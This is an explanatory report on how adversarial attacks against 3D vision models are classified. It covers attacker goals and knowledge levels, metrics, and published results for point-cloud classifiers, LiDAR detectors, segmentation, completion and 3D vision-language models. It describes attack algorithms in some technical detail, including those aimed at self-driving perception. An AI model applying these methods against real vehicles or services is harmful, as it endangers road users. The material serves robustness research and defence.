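# How adversarial attacks on 3D vision are classified, and what the comparison tables show

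## What is an adversarial attack on a 3D model, and what does a classification of attacks record?

An adversarial attack on a 3D model is a deliberate change to the model's input that makes the model give a wrong output. The model is a trained neural network that takes in the shape of an object or scene and returns, for example, the object's name. The altered input, called an adversarial example, stays close to the original, often so close that a person sees no difference. In a case from *Topo-ADV* (2026), small changes to a set of points on an airplane lead PointNet, a widely used network for 3D shapes, to classify the airplane as a piano.

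Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples for image recognition in 2013. Five years later Xiang, Qi and Li (2018), in *Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds*, built attacks on a network that takes 3D data directly. They put the attacker's task as a minimisation. Let F be the victim model (the trained model under attack), x the original input and t′ the wrong class that the attacker wants. The attacker looks for an input x′ that solves

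minimise D(x, x′) subject to F(x′) = t′

where D is a distance metric, a number for how far the altered input lies from the original. If any wrong answer will do, the condition becomes F(x′) ≠ y, with y the correct class. The difference between x and x′ is the perturbation. The distance term matters a good deal, since without it the attacker could simply replace the airplane with a piano.

The US standards institute, NIST (2025), separates attacks by the stage at which they happen. In an evasion attack, the category that includes adversarial examples, the attacker alters the inputs to a trained model. In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the training data or the model's parameters beforehand. Backdoor attacks need access at both stages because the attacker plants a pattern in the training data and later includes the same pattern in an input to the trained model. The attacks discussed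 below are all evasion attacks. Li, Xie and colleagues (2023) also limit *A Survey of Robustness and Safety of 2D and 3D Deep Learning* to evasion attacks, which they consider the more practical threat because these attacks require no access to the training data.

### Point clouds, meshes and voxels

Three formats for 3D shapes recur in this literature. A point cloud is an unordered set of points, each with an x, y and z coordinate. A mesh describes a surface as small flat faces, usually triangles, whose corners, called vertices, are joined by edges. A voxel grid divides space into equal cubes and marks each one as filled or empty. *Volumetric and Multi-View CNNs for Object Classification on 3D Data* (2016) describes a grid of 30 × 30 × 30, or 27,000 cubes, as having a 3D resolution of 30. Shapes are often converted from one format to another before they reach the model. For instance, most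 test point clouds in this field are made by sampling points on the faces of meshes.

Most of the attacks target point clouds. One reason, according to *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on 3D Point Cloud Classification* (Naderi and Bajić, 2023), is that point clouds come straight from the scanner, so they capture shape precisely, and many safety-critical applications prefer them. Self-driving cars typically use a LiDAR scanner, which measures distance with laser pulses and returns a point cloud of the scene.

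Each pixel in an image has a fixed place in a grid, so an attacker can change only its colour. A point cloud has no grid, and its points can be listed in any order without changing the object. A bare point has a position but no colour. The attacker's three basic options are therefore to shift existing points, add new ones or drop some. Adding and dropping have no counterpart in a fixed-size image. Xiang and colleagues allowed shifting and adding but ruled out dropping, so that the points would still cover the object's surface. *Cage-Based Deformation for Transferable and Undefendable Point Cloud Attack* (2025) and *Beyond Defenses* (2026) still use the three-way split. It leaves out some attacks, such as those that rotate the whole object or work on meshes or voxels, which is why Li and colleagues sort 3D attacks by algorithm instead.

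Because of these differences, several methods from image research don't work on point clouds. Some image attacks blend two pictures pixel by pixel to find where the model's prediction changes, but blending two point clouds coordinate by coordinate deforms the shape. Researchers usually measure an image perturbation by subtracting one picture from the other, but points that an attacker adds have no counterparts in the original cloud, so point clouds need their own distance metrics.

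It is less clear whether all this makes 3D attacks harder. Naderi and Bajić hold that adversarial examples are typically easier to create in 2D because the input space is smaller. But 3D inputs don't necessarily contain more values. A standard test cloud of 1,024 points has 3,072 coordinates, as many values as a tiny colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels. The extra freedom in 3D comes from being able to place a new point anywhere and change the number of points.

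### PointNet and its critical points

Qi, Su and colleagues (2016), in *PointNet*, designed a network around the missing order. It works in three steps. A small network h processes each point separately, always with the same parameters, and turns its coordinates into a list of K numbers (1,024 in the standard version). Max pooling then compares the lists of all the points and keeps, for each of the K positions, only the largest value. A final network γ turns this one pooled list into a score for each class, and the highest score wins. As a formula,

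f({x₁, …, xₙ}) = γ(max(h(x₁), …, h(xₙ)))

with the maximum taken position by position. Since a maximum does not depend on the order of its arguments, neither does the output. The full network adds two small alignment networks, which do not change the principle.

A small example shows what max pooling discards. Suppose h returns two numbers per point, and a cloud has three points with the values (0.2, 0.9), (0.7, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.4). The pooled list is (0.7, 0.9). Neither number comes from the point with (0.5, 0.4), so deleting that point leaves the output unchanged. Deleting the point with (0.2, 0.9) changes the pooled list to (0.7, 0.4), and adding a point with (0.8, 0.3) to the original cloud changes it to (0.8, 0.9). In both cases the class may change.

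A point is critical if it supplies at least one maximum. Qi and colleagues proved that the output stays the same as long as all critical points remain and any new points stay inside a larger set, the "upper-bound shape". They also proved that a cloud has at most K critical points, but with K = 1,024 and a cloud of 1,024 points, every point could still be critical. Their experiments give better evidence that few points matter. When they deleted half the points at random, accuracy fell by only 3.8%. In a similar test, the accuracy of VoxNet, a network for voxel grids, fell from 86.3% to 46.0%.

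Robustness to random loss does not protect a network against an attacker who chooses the points. The critical points show where a change matters, and anyone with access to the network can compute them. Xiang and colleagues used them to decide where to add small clusters of extra points near an object. They took eight objects of the target class, found the 32 most important critical points of each, grouped these by position and started their clusters there.

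### Tasks and test sets

Attacks differ by the victim model's task. In classification, the model names the object, and PointNet returns one score per class. In segmentation, the model labels every point, for example as chair leg or chair seat, so it returns n × m scores for a cloud of n points with m possible labels. In detection, the model finds objects in a scene and draws a box around each.

The most common test set for classification is ModelNet40, with 12,311 computer-aided design (CAD) models in 40 categories such as airplane, chair and table. *3D ShapeNets* (2014) introduced the full collection, ModelNet, which consists largely of CAD models from the web. The standard split of ModelNet40 has 9,843 models for training and 2,468 for testing. Most researchers follow Qi and colleagues in sampling 1,024 points from each model and scaling them to a unit sphere.

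These objects are clean and complete, unlike scans of real things. *Revisiting Point Cloud Classification* (Uy, Pham and colleagues, 2019) therefore introduced ScanObjectNN, a set of 2,902 objects in 15 categories taken from scans of indoor scenes, with holes, noise and, in some versions, pieces of the background. Some versions are labelled "perturbed" because the researchers shifted, rotated or rescaled the box they used to cut out each object, not because of any attack. They then tested six classifiers trained on ModelNet40 on the categories that the two sets share, and none reached 50% accuracy. PointNet, which scored 89.2% on ModelNet40, scored 42.3% on the easiest version of the scans, and 79.2% after training on scans. Because a model can misclassify most of its inputs without any attack, an error rate under attack means little without the error rate before it.

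Both sets are still in use. *Multimodal Robust Prompt Distillation for 3D Point Cloud Models* (2025) tests a defence on each against eight attacks. On ModelNet40, the undefended model classifies 70.99% of clean objects correctly, but none under four of the attacks.

Many attacks on detectors use KITTI, a set of street scenes for research on self-driving cars. According to the benchmark's page, cvlibs' *Object Detection Evaluation*, the 3D part has 7,481 point clouds for training and 7,518 for testing, each with a matching camera image. It scores a detector by how much its predicted boxes overlap the true ones.

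### One row of a table

Surveys condense each attack into a row. Li and colleagues list the attack by Xiang and colleagues under the name 3DAdv, and the main fields of its row look like this when turned on their side:

| Field | Entry for 3DAdv | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Targeted | Must the model give one wrong output chosen in advance, or will any wrong output do? |
| Knowledge | White-box | How much does the attacker know about the victim model? |
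| Interface | Digital | Where does the change enter the system: the data file, the object or the sensor? |
| Method | Gradient | How does the attacker find the change? |
| Distance | L2, Chamfer | Which number measures the size of the change? |
| Success rate | 99% | On what share of inputs does the attack reach its goal? |

The entries follow from the experiment. Xiang and colleagues took 25 test objects from each of the ten largest ModelNet40 classes and tried to make PointNet misclassify each object as each of the other nine classes, for a total of 2,250 object-target pairs. They searched using gradients, the rates at which PointNet's class scores change as the points move. Computing gradients requires full knowledge of the network's parameters, so the attack is labeled "white-box". It is also labeled "digital" because they edited the coordinates in the file and built no physical object.

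Goal, knowledge and interface make up what security researchers call the threat model, a description of the attacker's situation. NIST classifies attacks on much the same basis, by stage, goal, capability and knowledge. The other fields describe the technique (method and distance) and measure its result (success rate). The row has room for only one success rate, so that figure can stand for several results. Shifting points or adding scattered ones worked on 100% of the pairs, adding three clusters worked on 99.3%, and adding a single miniature airplane worked on 54.6%.

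### Where 3D attacks begin

Researchers disagree about whether an attack is "3D" when the attacker changes a solid object but the victim model receives only a picture of it. In a well-known example, Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle with a surface pattern that causes an image classifier to mislabel it. Li and colleagues call this a 2D attack because the model's input is a camera image.

They treat *MeshAdv* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2018) in the same way, although its attack is more thoroughly three-dimensional. *MeshAdv* moves the vertices of a mesh and leaves its surface a uniform colour, so the attack relies on shape alone. A renderer, a program that computes a picture of a 3D scene, then produces the image. The attack targets image models, namely the classifiers DenseNet and Inception-v3 and the detector YOLOv3. *Adversarial Attacks Beyond the Image Space* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues,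 2017) writes such a pipeline as f[r(X)], where X is the scene, r the renderer and f the image model, and changes the surface directions, lighting and material in X.

*RenderBender*, a 2025 survey by Hull, Wang and colleagues, counts all such work as 3D adversarial attacks. It covers attacks that use differentiable rendering, which lets an attacker compute how each property of a scene affects the model's output. Nearly all the victim networks it lists take images, and the heading for point clouds has a single entry. One argument for this usage is that the attacker does work in three dimensions, and the property they change affects how often the attack succeeds. When Zeng and colleagues attacked the image classifier AlexNet, changing pixels succeeded on 100% of the objects, changing surface directions on 89% and changing the lighting on 30%.

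This report uses "3D attack" in the narrower sense of an attack on a model that takes 3D data. Naderi and Bajić also define 3D adversarial examples by the model's input, though they include only point clouds, and Xiang and colleagues distinguish their work from earlier "3D" attacks because those only project objects onto 2D images. The main reason for the narrower sense is that the attacked model's input determines what the fields of a table row can mean. Adding or dropping points is possible only against a model that takes points, and critical points exist only in a network that pools over points. The success of an attack through a renderer depends on camera position and lighting, neither of which applies to a point cloud classifier. A table that mixed the two kinds of attack would list success rates together that measure different things.

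The narrower sense separates closely related attacks. Xiao and colleagues keep their meshes smooth by penalising neighbouring vertices that move in different directions, and a later attack that hides a car from LiDAR with a mesh on its roof uses the same type of penalty. Only the later attack counts as a 3D attack, because its victim takes 3D input. NIST avoids this split by classing LiDAR as "image" along with other kinds of imaging, but that hides the differences that matter for point clouds. Some victims take both images and 3D data, such as self-driving systems that combine a camera with a LiDAR. Li and colleagues include an attack on one such system in their 3D table, and this report also counts an attack as 3D if at least one of the victim's inputs is 3D. An attack on a detector that takes only camera images does not qualify, even if the detector outputs 3D boxes.

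## What does the attacker want the model to get wrong?

Attack tables usually describe the goal as either "targeted" (one wrong output chosen in advance) or "untargeted" (any wrong output). Both terms come from classification, where the output is one class from a fixed list. Other 3D models output bounding boxes, a label for every point, whole shapes or sentences, so the goal of an attack on them needs a fuller description.

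### Classification

Let Zₖ(x′) be the logit, or raw score, that a classifier gives class k for the altered input x′. With y again the correct class and t′ the target, the two conditions are

targeted: Zₜ′(x′) > Zₖ(x′) for every class k other than t′

untargeted: Zₖ(x′) > Z_y(x′) for at least one class k other than y

On ModelNet40, which has 40 classes, a targeted attack succeeds only if the target class scores higher than all 39 others, while an untargeted attack succeeds if any wrong class scores higher than the correct one. Every targeted success is therefore also an untargeted success, but the reverse is rarely true. If an untargeted attack's wrong answers were spread evenly across the 39 wrong classes, 2.6% of them would match a given target.

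A chosen target also tends to require a larger perturbation. Suppose that turning a certain chair into a toilet takes a change of size 0.1, turning it into a sofa takes 0.2 and turning it into an airplane takes 0.9. An untargeted attacker can use the smallest change that reaches any of the 39 wrong classes, whereas a targeted attacker has to make whatever change the target requires. In *AdvPC* (2019), the untargeted attack tended to produce a class similar to the correct one, such as a toilet for a chair. This attack has to fool a classifier even after a second network has cleaned up the point cloud. Two earlier attacks did not show the effect, so it may depend on the second network.

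A targeted attack can still have a high success rate. Xiang and colleagues' point-shifting attack succeeded on every pair of object and target. It sets no fixed limit on the size of the change, so a difficult target can lead to a larger change instead of a failure.

### Detection

A detector returns boxes, each with a class, position, size, heading and confidence score. Attackers try to hide a real object, invent one that isn't there (a "ghost"), or move, turn or relabel a box. "Any wrong output" is too loose a goal, because a box that is a few centimetres off is already wrong. *Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* (You, Xu and Demetriou, 2026) describes hiding an object as more dangerous than inventing one because it is more likely to cause a fatal collision.

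Both goals depend on a rule for when a box matches an object. The usual rule uses intersection over union (IoU), the volume that two boxes share divided by the total volume they cover. With a threshold θ, the conditions become

hiding object B: IoU(b, B) < θ for every box b that the detector returns

inventing an object: the detector returns a box b with IoU(b, B) < θ for every real object B

If a car is 4 metres long and the predicted box is the right size but sits 1 metre too far forward, the two boxes share 3 metres of length and together cover 5, so the IoU is 0.6. This counts as a correct detection at θ = 0.5, but at θ = 0.7, a common value for cars, it counts as both a missed car and a false detection. An attack that only moves boxes can therefore look like one that hides objects.

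The attack by You and colleagues is scored by the share of targeted objects it hides. It divides the LiDAR's view into wedges one degree wide and disturbs the points in the wedges that matter most to the detector. In recorded street scenes from the nuScenes dataset, disturbing 20 wedges hid 96.55% of the targeted cars, which were all 5 to 8 metres ahead. Some attacks on detectors do not target any one object. The survey *3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2022) mentions one that falsifies the car's record of its own movement. The software uses this record to correct each LiDAR sweep, so a false record distorts the whole scene.

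The standard measure of a detector's overall performance is average precision, which combines the share of returned boxes that are correct with the share of real objects found, across all confidence levels. In *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues (2026) ran five attacks on four detectors and recorded the drop in average precision separately from the drop in confidence. Attacks can rank differently on the two measures. For cars in nuScenes, deleting points cut the average precision of the detector FocalFormer3D by 20.6% and its confidence by only 2.5%. An attack on the detector's internal features cut average precision by 17.5% and confidence by 37.1%. An attacker would therefore choose point deletion to make the detector miss cars and the feature attack to make its confidence scores unreliable.

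Chandorkar and colleagues also examined the objects that the detectors still found after an attack. Heading was the most sensitive part of the box, and deleting points left FocalFormer3D with relatively few wrong predictions but large heading errors. A table of average precision alone would show little of this. When they report a success rate, they leave out objects that the detector missed before the attack, since counting these would credit the attack with the detector's own errors. They also count the attack as successful on an object if the predicted class is right but its confidence falls below 0.15. Their way of calculating the rate made little difference on the Waymo driving dataset, where it gave results within 0.02 of the standard one.

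### Segmentation

In segmentation, the attacker must also choose which points the model should mislabel. These may be all the points in the scene or only those on one pedestrian. An untargeted attacker wants F(x′)ᵢ ≠ yᵢ for each chosen point i, where yᵢ is the point's correct label. A targeted attacker wants F(x′)ᵢ = tᵢ, where tᵢ is the wrong label chosen for that point. An attack may succeed on only some of the chosen points.

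Two common measures are accuracy and mean overlap, or mean IoU. Accuracy is the share of points labelled correctly. The overlap for a class is the number of points that have its label in both the truth and the prediction, divided by the number that have it in either, and mean overlap is the average over all classes. Suppose a room has 950 floor points and 50 chair points, all labelled correctly, and an attack makes the model label every chair point as floor. Accuracy falls from 100% to 95%. Overlap falls to 95% for the floor and zero for the chair, so mean overlap falls from 100% to 47.5%. An attack that erases a small object may therefore lower mean overlap much more than accuracy.

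The choice also affects how effective a defence looks. *PointACL* (2022) uses an untargeted attack on scans of indoor rooms to test a method for training more robust networks. The method raised accuracy under attack by 25.23% and mean overlap by 13.52% compared with a baseline.

### Reconstruction and completion

Some models return a shape. An autoencoder compresses a point cloud into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the cloud from that list, for example to save storage. Lang, Kotlicki and Avidan (2020), in *Geometric Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on 3D Point Clouds*, attacked such a network so that a slightly altered bench came out as a car. With S the original cloud, Q the altered one, T the target shape and f the autoencoder, their main attack looks for the Q that minimises

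CD(f(Q), T) + λ · CD(Q, S)

CD is the Chamfer distance, the average distance from each point in one cloud to the nearest point in the other. The first term pulls the output towards the target, the second keeps the input close to the original, and λ sets their relative weight.

This goal is targeted, but the attacker can't use a class label to check whether it has been reached. Lang and colleagues therefore divide the output's distance from the target by the autoencoder's error in rebuilding the real target, CD(f(T), T). A ratio of 1 means that the autoencoder produces as good a car from the altered bench as from the car itself. The ratio averaged 1.11 over 3,900 pairs of source and target. But the targets were favourable, because for each source they tried five shapes from the target class that already resembled it and kept the one that worked best.

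They then gave the rebuilt shapes to a classifier, which assigned the target class to 55.3% of them and a class other than the source's to 88.6%, so targeted success was again lower than untargeted success. The targeted rate looks low for an attack with a ratio of 1.11 partly because the classifier recognised only 64.6% of the rebuilt real targets, as the chosen shapes lay near the border between two classes.

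Completion is a related task in which the model receives a partial scan and fills in the missing surface. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *PointCA*, state the goal as

d(f(X′), Y) ≤ γ

where X′ is the altered partial scan, Y a complete object from another category, d a distance between clouds and γ a small threshold. They note that a success rate has no precise definition for this task. As a substitute they count the attacks whose error ratio, calculated much as Lang and colleagues do, stays below a cut-off. Nearly 30% of their attacks on one model, PCN, had a ratio below 1, and the majority had a ratio below 2. Whether the attack succeeds on a minority or a majority of inputs therefore depends on where one puts the cut-off.

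Classification results for the completed shapes are similarly mixed. In one test, accuracy on the original class fell from 77.9% to 16.7%, which would be a strong result for an untargeted attack. On average, though, classifiers assigned the target's label to only about 32% of the completed shapes.

Attacks that fool a classifier do not transfer to these models. Lang and colleagues fooled a classifier on 100% of their inputs with the point-shifting attack of Xiang and colleagues. After the altered clouds passed through the autoencoder, the rate fell to 1%, because the autoencoder rebuilt the original shape. Hu and colleagues likewise found that perturbations made for a classifier brought completed shapes no closer to the target than random noise did.

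### Models that answer in text

A 3D vision-language model takes a point cloud and a written question and answers in words, so the attacker can choose any sentence as the target. *On the Adversarial Robustness of 3D Large Vision-Language Models* (Liu and Cheung, 2026) attacks two such models, PointLLM and GPT4Point, with full access to their parameters. In both models, an encoder turns the points into features, which are lists of numbers, and a language model uses these to write the answer.

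The "vision attack" shifts points to change the features. The untargeted version pushes the features away from those of the original object, and the targeted version pulls them towards those of a chosen other object. The "caption attack" shifts points to change the final text, making the correct description less probable or a chosen description more probable.

In the first test the models had to name the object in their own words. A targeted attack succeeded if the answer matched the target category, and an untargeted attack if the answer was any category except the correct one. The success rates on ModelNet40 were:

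| Model | Attack | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointLLM | Vision | 85.4% | 14.1% |
| PointLLM | Caption | 82.6% | 12.1% |
| GPT4Point | Vision | 92.9% | 17.9% |
| GPT4Point | Caption | 91.7% | 17.1% |

The targeted attacks failed far more often even though they deformed the objects more, by two to five times as much in Chamfer distance.

Liu and Cheung attribute the difficulty of targeted attacks to the encoder, whose features they consider too irregular to steer with small movements of points. To support this, they reran the targeted caption attack with no limit on the perturbation. Shifting points in PointLLM's input succeeded on 16.0% of ModelNet40 objects, while changing the features directly succeeded on 48.9%. This places the obstacle in the encoder, but it doesn't show that the model resists targeted attacks. With no limit, the attack could replace the input with an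 object from the target category, so successful inputs certainly exist, and the 16.0% rate reflects the search's failure to find them more than any resistance in the model.

In a second test, the models described objects in detail, and GPT-4 scored each description from 0 to 100 by how many attributes it shared with a reference text. The untargeted vision attack lowered the score against the correct description from 46.6 to 26.4 for PointLLM and from 48.4 to 9.9 for GPT4Point. The targeted caption attack raised the score against the attacker's chosen description from 4.0 to 9.6 for PointLLM and from 4.2 to 27.7 for GPT4Point. There is no threshold score at which such an attack counts as successful, and even without an attack, both models scored below 50.

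### One column for unlike quantities

Surveys that cover several tasks need more than two labels in the goal column. Hull and colleagues list five goals for attacks that rely on differentiable rendering. Among 24 attack papers, they count 18 on causing misclassification, 17 on misdetection, 10 on reduced confidence, one on wrong motion estimates and one on wrong depth estimates.

Hull and colleagues can assign a paper several goals, which is why the counts add up to 47. The categories themselves also overlap. Detectors usually discard boxes with low confidence, so lowering an object's score far enough hides it. "Misdetection" covers missing objects, misplaced boxes, duplicates and background mistaken for an object, while "misclassification" includes both targeted and untargeted attacks. The counts are a rough guide to what researchers have tried, mostly against image models, but they cannot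 show how many attacks had to produce one particular error.

Each task also has its own measures:

| Task | Possible goal | Common measures |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | A chosen wrong class, or any wrong class | Success rate |
| Detection | A missing, invented or misplaced box | Share of objects hidden, drop in average precision |
| Segmentation | Wrong labels on some or all points | Drop in accuracy or in mean overlap |
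| Reconstruction and completion | The shape of another object | Distance from the target, where lower is better for the attacker |
| Text | A wrong or a chosen description | Success rate, score from a judge |

These numbers have no common scale. A success rate counts separate inputs, average precision describes a whole test set, and a reconstruction error measures distance. A 40% success rate, a 40% drop in average precision and an error ratio of 1.4 therefore don't show which attack is strongest. Even within one task, two measures can rank attacks differently, as the figures for FocalFormer3D show.

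### The model's output or the vehicle's behaviour

All these goals concern a model's output, but someone attacking a self-driving car presumably cares more about what the car does. *SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a review of 53 papers on the security of AI in self-driving cars, lists goals of this kind. The attacker may want to cause a safety hazard such as a collision, make the car break a traffic rule, or limit its mobility, for example by making it stop for an obstacle that does not exist.

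A wrong output often causes none of these. The missed object may be too far away to matter for emergency braking, or the software that tracks objects over time may make up for the miss. Shen and colleagues found that only 25.4% of the works they reviewed tested the effect on driving. They also simulated attacks on stop sign detection under 45 combinations of speed, weather and lighting, and the results for the detector and for the car often contradicted each other. That experiment used cameras, but tracking and planning also come after detection in LiDAR systems, so there is little reason to expect the two results to match more closely in 3D.

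Stating every goal as vehicle behaviour would create other problems. A classifier tested on ModelNet40 has no vehicle, and the same detection error may cause a crash at one speed but not at another. Shen and colleagues themselves note that driving results are comparable only if researchers use the same scenarios and calculate the measures the same way. An error in the model's output is easier to reproduce because it depends only on the model and the input.

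A table can avoid the choice by using two fields, one for the error in the output and one for the effect on driving, with the second left empty unless someone has tested it. The turned boxes that Chandorkar and colleagues found would go only in the first field, because they tested detectors, not driving. They argue, plausibly, that a wrong heading could mislead the software that predicts where other cars will go. The second field could also cover attacks that never produce a wrong output, such as one that delays the detector until its answer comes too late, though Shen and colleagues found no work with that goal.

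## What does the attacker know about the model?

Attack tables usually describe the attacker's knowledge as white-box, grey-box or black-box, meaning full, partial or no knowledge of the victim model's internals. Attacks with the same label can differ greatly. One black-box attack may need to query the victim model 10,000 times for each object, while another needs no queries at all.

### Knowledge and capability

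*Adversarial Machine Learning*, the NIST taxonomy by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), separates what an attacker knows from what an attacker can do. It lists six capabilities. Four are control over the training data, the model's parameters, its source code and the trained model's inputs. The fifth, query access, lets the attacker submit inputs and see the model's predictions. The sixth, "label limit", concerns poisoning attacks and records whether the attacker can also choose the labels of the training data. An evasion attack needs control over the inputs and sometimes query access.

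An attacker's knowledge can include the model's architecture (the arrangement of its layers), its parameters, its training data and any defences around it. The ability to overwrite the parameters is a capability rather than knowledge. Someone who downloads an open-source detector knows all its parameters, but may have no way to influence a car that runs it except by placing an object near the road. By contrast, a customer of a cloud service can submit any file but doesn't know the model that processes it.

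Li and colleagues rank attackers by knowledge and ability together. The weakest attacker can change test data and see only labels. The next four, in order of increasing strength, can see the model's confidence, read its parameters and training data, modify the training data, and modify the parameters. They argue that an attacker's abilities usually determine what the attacker knows. This is true of queries, which give the attacker knowledge, but not of the open-source detector.

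### Where grey-box begins and ends

Vassilev and colleagues define a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including the training data. An attacker who knows the model and its parameters but not the training data is grey-box in their scheme. Applied strictly, these definitions would make most "white-box" attacks on point clouds grey-box, because computing a gradient takes the architecture and parameters but no training data. Naderi and Bajić notice a similar problem, and accept that an attack could also count as grey-box if the attacker has access to all of a model's parameters but doesn't use them all. They found very few attacks on point clouds whose inventors call them grey-box.

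Sources also disagree about the border between grey-box and black-box attacks. Li and colleagues write that there is "no clear dividing line" between the three levels. They call an attack black-box if the attacker sees only the classification results, and grey-box if it falls between that and white-box. Naderi and Bajić allow a black-box attacker any access to the model's input and output. Attacks that read confidence scores are therefore black-box for Naderi and Bajić, as they are for Vassilev and colleagues. They seem grey-box under Li and colleagues' definition, because Li and colleagues rank seeing confidence scores a step above seeing labels. The broader definition of black-box is more common in work on point clouds, and the sections below follow it.

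The label "white-box" alone in a table doesn't show whether the attacker knew about the defence. In *Shape-invariant 3D Adversarial Point Clouds*, Huang, Dong and colleagues (2022) ran white-box attacks on a PointNet protected by a filter that removes outliers, points unusually far from their neighbours. The attack of Xiang and colleagues succeeded on 99.9% of objects without the filter and on 12.0% with it. This attack uses full knowledge of the network but doesn't account for the filter, so against the whole system it is closer to a grey-box attack. Vassilev and colleagues also class adaptive attacks, which are designed with the defence in mind, as white-box.

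### Queries that return scores

If the victim model returns a score for every class, an attacker can estimate its gradient without seeing its parameters. The attacker moves one coordinate by a small amount, queries the model again and divides the change in score by the size of the move. Repeating this for every coordinate in a cloud of 1,024 points takes 3,072 queries, plus one for the original cloud, and the estimate is valid only near that cloud. It takes fewer queries to try small changes one at a time and keep those that lower the score of the correct class. SimBA, an attack from image research, does this in randomly chosen directions.

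Huang and colleagues choose the directions with the help of a surrogate, a model that the attacker holds and knows completely. For each point, they fit a plane to the neighbouring points and allow the point to move only within that plane, so that it stays close to the object's surface. They then compute how fast the surrogate's margin, the score of the correct class minus the highest other score, changes as the point moves. If g₁ and g₂ are the rates of change along the plane's two axes, the point's sensitivity is

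s = √(g₁² + g₂²)

This is the fastest rate of change in any direction in the plane. A point with rates of 0.3 and 0.4 has a sensitivity of 0.5, which occurs in the direction (0.3, 0.4).

The attacker first queries the victim at this stage. They start with the most sensitive point, move it a fixed step in its best direction, and keep the move if the victim's score for the correct class falls. They also try the opposite direction, because that may lower the score instead. The attacker goes through the points once, so a cloud of 1,024 points needs at most 2,049 queries, including one for the original cloud.

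The method works only if different models are sensitive to the same points, which Huang and colleagues checked. When they took the most sensitive 30% of points in each cloud, two models shared 75.8% of them on average, compared with 30% for random choices. With DGCNN, another point cloud classifier, as the surrogate, the average number of queries on ModelNet40 was:

| Victim | SimBA | SimBA+ | Shape-invariant attack |
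|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet++ | 683.8 | 603.4 | 417.0 |
| SimpleView | 119.5 | 115.8 | 101.6 |
| CurveNet | 114.5 | 98.9 | 81.5 |
| PAConv | 73.2 | 67.4 | 53.9 |

All three attacks succeeded on at least 94.9% of objects. The saving in queries ranges from 12% to 39%, depending on the victim and the attack used for comparison. SimBA+ is the fairer comparison because it also uses a surrogate, and the saving over it is 12% to 31%. Replacing DGCNN with the older PointNet as the surrogate increased the number of queries by only 3% to 6% on the three victims tested. *Eidos* (2024) later used the same kind of sensitivity ranking in its own black-box attack.

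### Queries that return only a label

A label is much less informative than a score because most small changes leave it the same. It changes only at the decision boundary, where the model switches from one class to another, so an attacker who sees only labels has to search there. Tao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *3DHacker*, developed such an attack for point clouds. It has four steps:

1. Blend the original object with objects of other classes until the victim mislabels the result, and keep the mislabelled blend closest to the original. Instead of coordinates, the attack blends the spectra of the clouds, which describe each shape as a sum of coarse and fine components.
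2. Move the blend towards the original by binary search, checking the label each time, until it lies just on the wrong side of the boundary.
3. Add 50 different random shifts to this cloud and query the label of each result. Average the shifts, counting a shift as positive if the label is wrong and as negative if it is correct.
4. Move the cloud along this average, then return to the boundary by another binary search towards the original. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for 200 rounds.

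As a formula, the average in step 3 is

(1/B) · Σ φ(x′ + vᵢ) vᵢ

where B is the number of shifts, vᵢ is one of them and φ is +1 for a wrong label and −1 for the correct one. Suppose there are only two coordinates, and the shifts (1, 0) and (0, 1) give a wrong label while (−1, 0) and (0, −1) give the correct one. The average is then (0.5, 0.5), which points into the region of wrong labels. The attacker has obtained a rough gradient from yes-or-no answers.

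The attack needs a large number of queries. Step 3 alone takes 50 × 200 = 10,000 per object, before any binary search, while the score-based attack of Huang and colleagues needed 29.9 on average to fool PointNet. The gap in running time is much smaller, presumably because a researcher can send queries to a local model in batches. Tao and colleagues measured 1.16 seconds per cloud for their attack on PointNet and 0.58 seconds for the score-based one.

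The label-only attack has a reported success rate of 100% on PointNet, PointNet++ and DGCNN. The search starts from a cloud that the victim model already mislabels, which makes this rate less impressive, and later queries bring the cloud closer to the original. Reducing the shifts per round from 50 to 10 increased the final L2 distance for PointNet from 0.86 to 1.37. Compared with the score-based attack, the label-only attack had a smaller Hausdorff distance (the largest displacement of any point), 0.0136 against 0.0431, but a larger Chamfer distance, 0.0017 against 0.0003, because it moves every point.

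*Hard-Label Black-Box Attacks on 3D Point Clouds* (2024) keeps the two stages of finding a point cloud on the boundary and then moving it along the boundary. It adds information about the boundary's curvature to guide the movement.

### Transfer from a surrogate

In a transfer attack, the attacker creates an adversarial input using a surrogate model, then gives it to the victim model. The attacker can compute the surrogate's exact gradients, but not the victim's. The attack succeeds if the victim also makes a mistake on the input. Some attackers first query the victim to train a surrogate that imitates it. Others, including those who test transfer between standard point cloud classifiers, use a surrogate trained independently on the same data as the victim.

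Perturbations computed to fool one model rarely fool another unless they were designed to transfer. In *Rethinking Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Point Clouds from a Compact Subspace Perspective*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used the attack of Xiang and colleagues to perturb ModelNet40 objects against PointNet. The perturbed objects fooled PointNet 100% of the time, but fooled DGCNN only 1.4% of the time, PCT 4.9% and PointMamba 1.3%. These four classifiers have very different architectures, and a perturbation with 3,072 free coordinates can exploit peculiarities of one that the others don't share.

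Tang and colleagues' own attack, CoSA, restricts the perturbation to changes that are meaningful for the object's class. It uses an autoencoder to compress each cloud into 384 numbers. From the compressed training objects of a class it forms five prototypes, or typical shapes, and describes the object under attack as a mixture of them. The attacker then changes the prototypes instead of the individual points. The altered compressed object is

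z′ = (D + UΓ)α

where D holds the prototypes and α the object's mixing weights. U holds three directions of change, and Γ sets how far each prototype moves along each direction. The attacker adjusts U and Γ over 2,000 steps using the surrogate's gradients, turns z′ back into a point cloud and clips it to the budget.

CoSA used PointNet as the surrogate and changed no coordinate by more than 0.18. It fooled PointNet on 97.7% of objects, DGCNN on 55.1%, PCT on 48.8% and PointMamba on 62.7%. The prototypes account for much of the improvement. Without them, success dropped to 32.2% on DGCNN and hardly changed on PointNet, at 96.1%. But the older attack looks for the smallest change that fools its surrogate, and CoSA's average Chamfer distance was about 43 times as large. Part of the gain in transfer therefore probably comes from making larger changes within the 0.18 limit.

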